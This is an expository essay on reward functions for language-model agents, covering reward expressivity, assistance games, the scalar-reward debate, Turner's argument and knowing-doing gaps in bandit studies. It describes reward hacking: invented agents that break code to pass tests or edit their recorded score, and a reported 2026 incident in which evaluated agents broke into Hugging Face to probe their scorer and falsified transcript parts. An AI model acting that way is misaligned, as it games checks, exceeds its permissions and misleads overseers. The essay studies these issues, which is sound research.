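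Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences without continuity can still be represented numerically if each value is an ordered list of numbers. The list with the larger first entry is preferred, and later entries matter only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to decisions over many steps. When there is one unacceptable outcome, the list has two entries: the probability of avoiding that outcome and the expected reward.

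Weights can still enforce a priority between individual runs. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains a search agent with an answer score between 0 and 1 and a bonus of at most 0.25 for useful retrieval, so a run with a fully correct answer always scores higher than one with a completely wrong answer. As with CARE-PO, this ordering of runs does not carry over to policies.

The fifth condition concerns time. Let $u$ be the value of a history, and let $t \cdot X$ be turn $t$ followed by history $X$. Then for any two continuations $X$ and $Y$,

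$$u(t \cdot X) - u(t \cdot Y) = \gamma(t)\left[u(X) - u(Y)\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

An earlier turn may make the difference between two continuations less important, but it can't change which one is preferred. A developer who wants the agent to run the full test suite after editing code, but only a quick test after editing a comment, has preferences that violate this condition.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference meets all five conditions exactly when there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each turn such that

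$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The reward here is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the latest turn. Its scale is arbitrary, since doubling every reward leaves all preferences unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore compares rewards to sentences and preferences to their meaning. We can interpret a reward of 7 only once we know which behaviours it ranks above others.

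### A proof with two files

Suppose an agent writes two files and can name variables in either snake_case (`user_name`) or camelCase (`userName`). The developer likes both conventions equally but wants both files to use the same one.

Suppose also that the reward for writing a file depends only on which file it is and which convention the agent uses there. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the rewards for snake_case in the first and second file, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the rewards for camelCase. Both consistent choices should have the same total $M$:

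$$s_1 + s_2 = M, \qquad c_1 + c_2 = M.$$

The totals of the two inconsistent choices then add up to

$$(s_1 + c_2) + (c_1 + s_2) = (s_1 + s_2) + (c_1 + c_2) = 2M.$$

If both inconsistent choices scored less than $M$, their sum would be less than $2M$. At least one of them must therefore score as much as the consistent choices. The table shows an example with $s_1 = 0.7$, $s_2 = 0.3$, $c_1 = 0.4$ and $c_2 = 0.6$.

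| First file | Second file | Total | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake_case | snake_case | 1.0 | Yes |
| camelCase | camelCase | 1.0 | Yes |
| snake_case | camelCase | 1.3 | No |
| camelCase | snake_case | 0.7 | No |

Discounting the second file doesn't help, because it only rescales $s_2$ and $c_2$. Allowing the consistent choices to have different totals doesn't help either. The two inconsistent totals still have the same average as the two consistent ones, so the inconsistent totals can't both be below the lower consistent total.

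The argument follows Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives the example of an agent that must choose different actions in two states. Swapping the action labels in one of the states turns this into the naming task. The paper also gives the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

The naming task violates the condition on time. The developer prefers the second file to use the same naming convention as the first, whether that is snake_case or camelCase. Changing the convention used in the first turn therefore reverses the developer's ranking of the continuations.

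Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Developers do not choose goals at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often real goals have this problem.

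For a small environment whose rules are fully known, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. But even when a goal has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. For example, if the developer settles the naming problem by rewarding only snake_case, the reward will be wrong in a project that already uses camelCase.

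Rewards also can't express a preference about situations that never arise. Suppose two agents behave identically in every training run, but one would misuse a leaked password if it found one. Their returns are equal under any reward function. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that policies that produce the same histories are equally good. A developer who cares about the difference has to put a leaked password into some of the training tasks.

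### Rewards that depend on the history

One reply is to let the reward for the second file depend on the first. The agent could get 0 for the first file, then 1 for the second if the names match. Outcome rewards already allow this, since a check at the end of the run can read both files.

This reply works for any goal that meets the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for turn $t$ after history $h$ as the value that the turn adds:

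$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The rewards then add up to the value of the whole run. Consistency can therefore be rewarded, but the proof shows that the reward must depend on the convention already in use. A Markov reward is enough if the state includes the contents of both files.

A reward that can depend on anything in the history is harder to compute and to learn from. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length. If the agent has ten options on each turn, for example, there are $10^{40}$ possible runs of 40 turns. Bowling and colleagues add that computing the reward may require remembering the whole run, which a system with limited resources may not be able to do.

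The reward may also come too rarely. Suppose the agent writes 40 files and picks one of two conventions at random for each. The chance that all 40 match is $2 \times 0.5^{40}$, or about 2 in a trillion, so the agent would almost never receive a reward given only for full consistency. Rewarding each file that matches the previous one gives feedback from the second file onwards. The software only has to store the last convention used, but this reward also gives partial credit to inconsistent projects.

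Remembering a few relevant facts also helps the agent generalise. A learner that treats every history as a separate state can't apply what it learned in one run to another run that differs by a single irrelevant command. If the state contains the file to be written and the convention in use, the same lesson applies to every project. A language model reads the history as text and can recognise similarities between runs, but it still has to work out which of 40 turns matters. If the harness has removed that turn from the context, the agent also has to read the first file again.

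Reward machines are a formal way to keep such a memory small. They divide a task into a fixed number of stages and use a different reward rule in each.

### Permission and rare disasters

Run C would have been acceptable if the user had agreed to the overwrite beforehand. If the reward for each turn depends only on what happens in that turn, the order of the turns does not affect the undiscounted return. A run in which the agent overwrites the file, then asks and gets a yes, therefore has the same return as one in which it asks and gets a yes first. No such reward can penalise only the run in which the agent asks afterwards.

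The software can solve this problem by keeping a list of files that the agent has permission to overwrite and penalising overwrites of any other file. The developer still has to decide how long permission lasts. For example, if the user edits a file after giving permission, the software should probably remove that file from the list.

Memory does not help with a limit such as "at most one run in 10,000 may destroy a user's work", because a run that destroys work has the same history whether such runs occur once in a hundred or once in a million. The developer can lower the reward for such a run, but this penalizes each loss without setting a maximum rate of losses.

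Goals that penalize risk can also cause trouble, because the best choice may depend on rewards the agent has already received. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Its score is the average total minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the total. If it always adds 1, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it adds 1 only after receiving 0, the total is always 1 and the variance is 0. For $\lambda$ above 2, the second policy scores higher, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it.

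Bowling and colleagues attribute this problem to the condition on time and solve it by adding the first reward to the state. This makes the second policy optimal under some reward. But ranking all lotteries by average minus variance also breaks independence, and adding memory of the run to the state can't correct that. With $\lambda = 1$, a certain 10 is better than a certain 0. If we mix each with an equal chance of 0, the preference reverses, because the first becomes a coin toss between 10 and 0, which scores $5 - 25 = -20$, while the second still scores 0.

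A developer can express some kinds of caution without breaking the first four conditions. Suppose the penalty is the square of the number of minutes of work destroyed in a run. Losing 100 minutes in one run out of 100 then gives an average penalty of 100 per run, while losing one minute in every run gives an average penalty of 1, even though the average loss is the same. The developer has to track the total loss during each run to compute this reward, but the reward is still a single number.

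*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what remains possible. For example, an agent might have to always leave the user able to undo its changes. Deleting a file is then acceptable in a project with backups but not in one without, so a reward that depends only on the deletion can't be right for both projects.

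### Instructions that the user revises

Suppose a user asks the agent to repair a date parser, then writes ten turns later, "Wait, leave the parser alone." If the reward still depends on the original instruction, the agent scores higher by ignoring the new message. If the reward depends on the latest instruction, the agent can score higher by influencing what the user asks for. For example, it might have a 40% chance of repairing the parser but be certain to succeed if it persuades the user to ask for a new comment instead.

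Assistance games avoid tying the reward to the wording of an instruction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human's actions.

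In the repair task, suppose editing the parser is worth +1 if the user wants it changed and −2 if the user needs it left alone, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent believes at first that there is an 80% chance that the user wants the change, editing is worth

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 0.4.$$

Asking first would be even better. If the user always answers correctly and asking reduces the reward by 0.05, asking is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 - 0.05 = 0.75$.

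Now the user writes the message. Suppose a user who wants the change would send it 5% of the time, and one who needs the parser left alone would send it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants the change falls to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18.$$

Editing is now worth about −1.45, so the agent stops without needing a separate rule requiring obedience. It also gains nothing by persuading the user to say something else, because that would not change $\theta$.

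This result depends on the agent's starting beliefs. If the agent had been 99.9% sure that the user wanted the change, the same message would have lowered its confidence only to about 98%, so the agent would have treated the message as a mistake and kept editing. The result also depends on how well the agent predicts what users with different goals would write.

The parameter $\theta$ stays fixed throughout the game, so the agent treats a revised instruction as new evidence about an unchanged goal. To represent a user who has changed their mind, the developer would have to let $\theta$ change over time or have it specify what the user wants in different circumstances.

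The human's best strategy can also be complicated. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players know the robot's starting probabilities, so the human can work out what the robot believes and choose actions partly to correct those beliefs. The number of possible goals is another difficulty. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, and uses an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

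In an assistance game, the agent still maximises the expected sum of a single number, so this does not contradict that part of the reward hypothesis. But the agent does not receive the number and has to infer it from the human's behaviour.

### The dispute over scalar reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, which is a different claim from the reward hypothesis. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for instance, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. On this view, designers don't need separate objectives for perception, memory or social intelligence, because maximising a simple reward in a rich enough environment requires all of them.

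"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as its main evidence. The program learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward given only for winning. The paper acknowledges that games are much narrower than the natural world, and it offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. It favours the general problem of maximising a scalar reward over special problems with several objectives, because a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

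Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse this last argument. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for several rewards are more general. They point out that a scalar cannot represent strict priorities and that weighted sums miss some trade-offs, as with the agent that checks some files. They also argue that animals have many drives, such as hunger and pain, that operate on different time scales and do not reduce to one signal.

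Vamplew and colleagues also argue from safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for every round pebble it collects, and that develops tools, persuades people and even starts a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a machine in a thought experiment that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. They want people to be able to see how an agent trades off its objectives and to adjust the trade-off after something goes wrong.

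The two papers partly answer different questions. An agent could acquire every ability on the squirrel's list from one reward and still pursue a goal that nobody wants, and Silver and colleagues do not say which reward would be safe. Separate rewards do not make an agent safe either, because it still needs a rule for choosing between them, and that rule can be wrong.

Later work narrows the disagreement. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that having several drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine them, and if their importance depends on the situation, the state can include the situation. This answers the point about hunger and pain. The paper argues that the difficulty is instead that some drives set minimum requirements, which break independence. Its title refers to *Three Dogmas of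 Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), which lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field.

Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express goals that a single reward cannot, but note that such goals break at least one of the paper's conditions. This can be a reason to doubt the goal or the condition, depending on the case. A circular preference is hard to act on, but a developer may have good reasons to set a limit on violations even though it breaks independence.

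Separate rewards are useful even when a single number could express the goal. *LEMUR* learns a separate reward from each source of human feedback, because a single score learned from comparisons can mix up different criteria. Vamplew and colleagues say an agent that has learned about each component can also adapt quickly when priorities change.

Separate logs of success, violations and spending have the same use. If the penalty for spending rises from 0.2 to 1 per dollar while the penalty for destroying work stays at 1, runs A to D score 0.60, −1.00, −0.25 and −0.10. The slow but harmless repair now ranks below the run that destroyed the user's work. The developer can learn this from the logs before training with the new penalty.

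## How far the theory describes an agent in use

A well-designed reward makes the wanted behaviour more likely in training, but the trained agent need not pursue that reward in use. Descriptions of agents often combine the claim that developers used a certain return to train or grade the agent with the claim that the agent, in use, chooses actions to maximise that return.

In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed during a run, so a success at turn 5 affects turn 6 only through the text in the context. Often nothing computes a reward. A programmer who asks for a repair gives the agent a sentence to interpret and does not run a hidden test that returns 1 for success. In training, the reward came from a program that the agent may never have seen.

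Training also cannot separate aims that earn the same return. The following three agents are invented.

| What the agent pursues | Return in training | In use, the test itself is wrong | In use, the agent can edit the recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working date parser | 1 | Reports the faulty test | Leaves the score alone |
| Passing tests | 1 | Breaks the parser to pass the test | Leaves the score alone |
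| A high recorded score | 1 | Breaks the parser if it expects the test to set the score | Edits the score |

If a group contains runs from all three, every advantage is zero, so GRPO does not favour one aim over another.

### Turner's argument and the replies

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward can shape a policy without becoming its goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising the rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped produce the action.

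The robot may later work out that pressing a button would produce reward. On Turner's account, knowing this does not by itself motivate it to press the button. If it has come to care about tidy rooms, it has a reason not to, because the resulting updates would change what it cares about.

The policy gradient is consistent with this account, because reward enters the update through the multiplier $A_t$ and need not be an input to the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$.

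One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but animals don't mainly aim at it. We therefore can't conclude that agents seek reward just because training selects for it. But this doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, because agents that seek reward also score well.

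Another objection is that reward is the optimization target of a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, attributes this view to the writer Gwern. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans explicitly for reward, maximises it, and he later limited the essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The narrower claim still covers most of the training methods for language-model agents, but not everything a harness can do. If a harness samples four responses and executes the one that a reward model scores highest, the whole system maximises that score over the four candidates, whatever the policy learned.

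For language models, the strongest reply to Turner is that a pretrained model has read about rewards, graders and benchmarks before its first reinforcement-learning update, whereas the robot in his example starts with no thoughts about reward. Suppose 2% of a model's runs contain reasoning about how the scorer works, and these succeed 90% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. The average score is 0.508, so runs with such reasoning have an average advantage of +0.392 and the others −0.008. By the mechanism Turner describes, training would strengthen reasoning about the scorer. He wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what pretraining changes.

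### Greedy choices in bandits and tic-tac-toe

An agent might also fail to maximise a return that it can see. Bandit problems test this, because the prompt can list every past action with its reward.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, first released in 2025, tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The agent had 50 presses on 5, 10 or 20 buttons with different average payoffs. The comparison was UCB, a standard algorithm that presses the button with the highest value of

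$$\bar{r}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has pressed it, $t$ is the total number of presses and $c$ sets the strength of exploration. With $c = 1$ and $t = 20$, a button with an average of 0.5 after 16 presses scores 0.93, while one that paid 0.3 on its only press scores 2.03. UCB therefore tries the neglected button again.

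The models explored much less. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models tried few new buttons after the tenth press. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The smallest model also tended to copy the most frequent action in its context, even when that action gave a low reward. It did so in 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the largest model.

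Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to write out UCB, calculate the scores and act on them. The table gives shares of all decisions.

| Calculation | Pressed the highest-scoring button | Pressed the best button already tried | Pressed another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

Schmied and colleagues state that 87% of the calculations were correct, although the top row of their table adds up to 90%. By the table's figures, the model followed its own correct calculation only 24% of the time and chose the best button it had already tried 64% of the time. Researchers call this failure to act on a correct conclusion the knowing-doing gap.

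A model can depart from UCB and still earn more than UCB does. With 20 buttons, UCB spends 20 of its 50 presses trying each one once, and the two larger models lost less reward than it did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run. The table is therefore better evidence that the model failed to follow its own reasoning than that it earned too little.

Reinforcement learning brought the models' behaviour closer to maximising the return. After 30,000 updates on the bandit rewards, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models lost less reward on new bandits. The share of buttons the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points, though its exploration fell before it rose. A bonus of 1 for each untried button raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. In tic-tac-toe, training raised the smaller model's average return from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent and from −0.95 to 0 against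 a strong search program.

Imitation worked even better on the bandits. When Schmied and colleagues trained the small model to copy 32,000 UCB runs, it matched UCB's performance, although the updates didn't use reward. An agent can therefore behave almost like a reward maximiser without having learned from reward, and learning from reward doesn't guarantee that behaviour.

### Learning from rewards in the context

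An experiment by Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), reported in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, seems at first to support the opposite view. They kept a model's weights fixed and let it attempt the same task repeatedly. Each prompt contained the earlier responses with their numerical rewards, and an instruction to try something different, build on the best attempts or choose between these two approaches.

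GPT-4.1's responses on the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, improved as the record of its earlier attempts and their rewards grew. The method also did better than Self-Refine and Reflexion, which rely on written criticism, and it worked on creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition maths. Performance dropped when Song and colleagues removed the rewards or shortened the record, so the gains did not come from repeated attempts alone.

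These results show that a model can use a number as an objective when the context supplies one, but not that it keeps using its training reward as an objective in later tasks. The researchers also told the model in the prompt that the numbers were rewards and asked it to explore or exploit, so part of the strategy came from them. In the Game of 24 and creative writing tasks, the same model also produced the rewards.

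The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Gemma also improved greatly when Schmied and colleagues made sure every button was tried once at the start. Models seem better at using rewards already in their context than at seeking missing information. The instruction to try a different answer supplies some of the exploration that Gemma lacked.

### Evidence from newer models

Tests from 2026 found similar failures in stronger models, although they used different tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and supplier health, affected costs. Each week the model read noisy signs of these conditions, wrote down an estimate of them and placed an order.

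They compared each model with two reference policies. A simple rule orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores the warning signs. A stronger policy maintains exact belief states from the same observations and chooses the cheapest of a small set of actions. The skill score is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{simple rule's cost} - \text{model's cost}}{\text{simple rule's cost} - \text{stronger policy's cost}}.$$

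In one episode, the costs were \$9,101 for the simple rule, \$8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5 and \$6,932 for the stronger policy. Compared with the simple rule, the model saved \$562 and the stronger policy saved \$2,169, so the model's skill was 562/2,169 ≈ 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Episodes cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
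| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected most problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that detected none. The models failed both by reacting too little and by reacting too much. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 identified a blocked port but counted 104 units delayed by the congestion as available stock and ordered nothing. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with large orders and fees that kept costing money after the canal reopened.

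Deb and Krishnan ran each model only once per episode. The stronger policy also used the simulation's true probabilities, while the models received a description in words, so some of their shortfall may be due to missing information. Missing information doesn't explain why two models did worse than the simple rule.

Smaller tests suggest where the gap arises. *PaperGuide* (2026) gave a similar UCB task to Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and chose the right button in 41.6% of those, so its main problem was working out the right choice rather than acting on it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds that most failures to use a tool appropriately arise after the model's internal activations already indicate whether it needs one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models in strategic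 games earn less than they would by choosing the best response to their own beliefs.

Reasoning before acting can narrow the gap. On tasks that all required a tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) takes the share of cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracts the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the reasoning version. Making sampling more random is not a substitute for reasoning. In two-armed bandits, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) finds that it mainly changes how behaviour looks, and the models still learn slowly and explore too little.

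Any behaviour maximises some return, because we can define a reward of 1 for exactly that behaviour. Saying that these models maximise some other return is therefore informative only if the proposed reward predicts new choices. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer such a reward from the moves of gpt-oss-20b in a small grid with a key and a locked door. They fitted a value to each state and predicted that the model would usually move to the more valuable neighbouring state.

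The fitted values predicted 29.2% of new moves when the model acted without reasoning and 45.2% when it reasoned first. Random guessing among four moves would predict 25%. The same method recovered much more structure from an ideal planner's moves, which suggests the method was not the only obstacle. Still, a more complex reward might predict the model's moves better.

Okcu and colleagues also compared each move with the best move given the beliefs about its position decoded from the model's activations. Reasoning reduced the average loss in fitted value from 0.467 to 0.268, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. They fitted the values separately with and without reasoning, so part of this drop may come from a change of scale.

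### Agents that tried to understand their scorer

The closest thing to score-seeking in real use is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 700 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

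Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. This resembles the first half of Turner's definition, a preference for reward without completing the task. But nobody gave the agents a choice between completing a task unscored and leaving it undone with a passing score. They may have been pursuing the score itself or trying to "pass the task" in whatever sense they understood it.

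The agents believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached the result in the intended way, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents therefore spent much of their effort getting past a check that didn't exist. The actual scoring rule would have been a poor guide to their behavior, so predicting what a score-seeking agent will do requires knowing what it believes about the scorer.

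Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give other agents information. An agent that maximises its own return would do this only if it expected enough in exchange. Describing each run as a separate episode with its own return doesn't capture such cooperation.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and lacked data on a small part of the activity. They had to delegate much of the analysis of more than a thousand long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says no undisclosed redaction was important to its conclusions. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

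The finding is about an evaluation's score and does not establish which training rewards contributed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. An answer would connect the agents' behaviour to their training history, which cannot be done just by observing them in use.

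### Actions that nobody can list

In a bandit problem, the agent chooses from a known set of actions, but a language-model agent acts by writing text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has only 100,000 choices for each token, but there are $10^{2{,}500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens, and nobody can list what they would all do.

A language model has too many possible responses for methods that go through every action. UCB cannot try each response once, and dynamic programming cannot find the largest $Q$ by checking them all. The policy gradient needs only the probability of the responses that the model wrote, which is one reason it suits language models. But it can reinforce only responses that appear, and a useful command with a probability of one in a million will take a million attempts on average to appear once.

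Experiments often add software to reduce the model's possible outputs to a short list of actions. In the bandit study, a program searched the model's text for the name of a button. If it found no valid choice, it pressed a button at random and subtracted 5 from the reward. For tic-tac-toe, Schmied and colleagues found that high performance required listing the legal moves in the prompt.

A harness can list a coding agent's tools, but a terminal accepts any command, including one that runs a program the agent has just written. A list of forbidden commands therefore gives weak protection. The agent in run C could have destroyed the user's work with an editing tool, a shell command, a script or a version-control command that restores an old file, so a violation signal should depend on what happens to the file.

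The names of actions also affect an agent's behaviour. In a standard bandit, renaming the options changes nothing, because the algorithm treats the names as arbitrary labels. But *Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that the meanings of the options' names bias how models from the OLMo, Qwen3 and Gemini families explore. Meaning can help, since an agent that understands "run tests" doesn't need to discover what it does by trial and error. A developer who renames a tool may also change the agent's behaviour, even though the formal problem stays the same.

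### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

So far, we have treated the model as the agent and the harness and tools as part of its environment. Where we draw that boundary affects what an experiment seems to show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can get around the knowing-doing gap by writing an algorithm and having an external interpreter run it. In the button task, Gemma could write a script that calculates the UCB scores and presses the highest-scoring button. Its weights would be the same, but the model and script together would now act on the calculation.

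Scripts also move decisions out of the policy. Suppose the coding agent writes a clean-up script that selects which files to delete. Writing and running the script are the agent's actions, while the deletions are consequences in the environment. If the agent writes and runs the script in the same episode, training can penalise the tokens that wrote it for a bad deletion. If the agent runs the script again in a later episode, the record of that episode doesn't contain those tokens, so training can penalise only the decision to run it.

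Sub-agents create a mathematical problem when they share the main agent's weights. The usual gradient leaves out the environment because its probabilities don't depend on $\theta$. If a sub-agent's answer is an observation $o_{t+1}$ and the sub-agent uses the same weights, they do. The gradient then needs another term:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

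Training software that masks the sub-agent's answer as tool output omits the second sum, which covers the sub-agent's tokens. A developer can either include those tokens as actions or freeze the sub-agent's weights. Freezing makes the sub-agent a fixed part of the environment until someone replaces it with a newer version.

The main agent also has to learn how good its helpers are. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) ran 30 trials in which language-model agents chose between two peers for 50 rounds. The agents usually settled on one peer within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one, whereas the bandit algorithm UCB concentrated on the better peer. If a developer improves a helper that the agent has already rejected, the agent may never find out.

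Even without scripts or sub-agents, a new harness can make a well-trained policy wrong. Suppose the training harness blocks any write to a file with unsaved edits and lets the agent continue safely. Writing without asking then scores 1, while asking first scores 0.95 because it takes the user's time, so training favours writing without asking. If the agent later runs in a harness without this protection and 20% of files have unsaved edits, writing without asking scores 0.8, while asking first still scores 0.95. A developer therefore has to test the agent again in the new harness, even though it maximised the return it was trained on.
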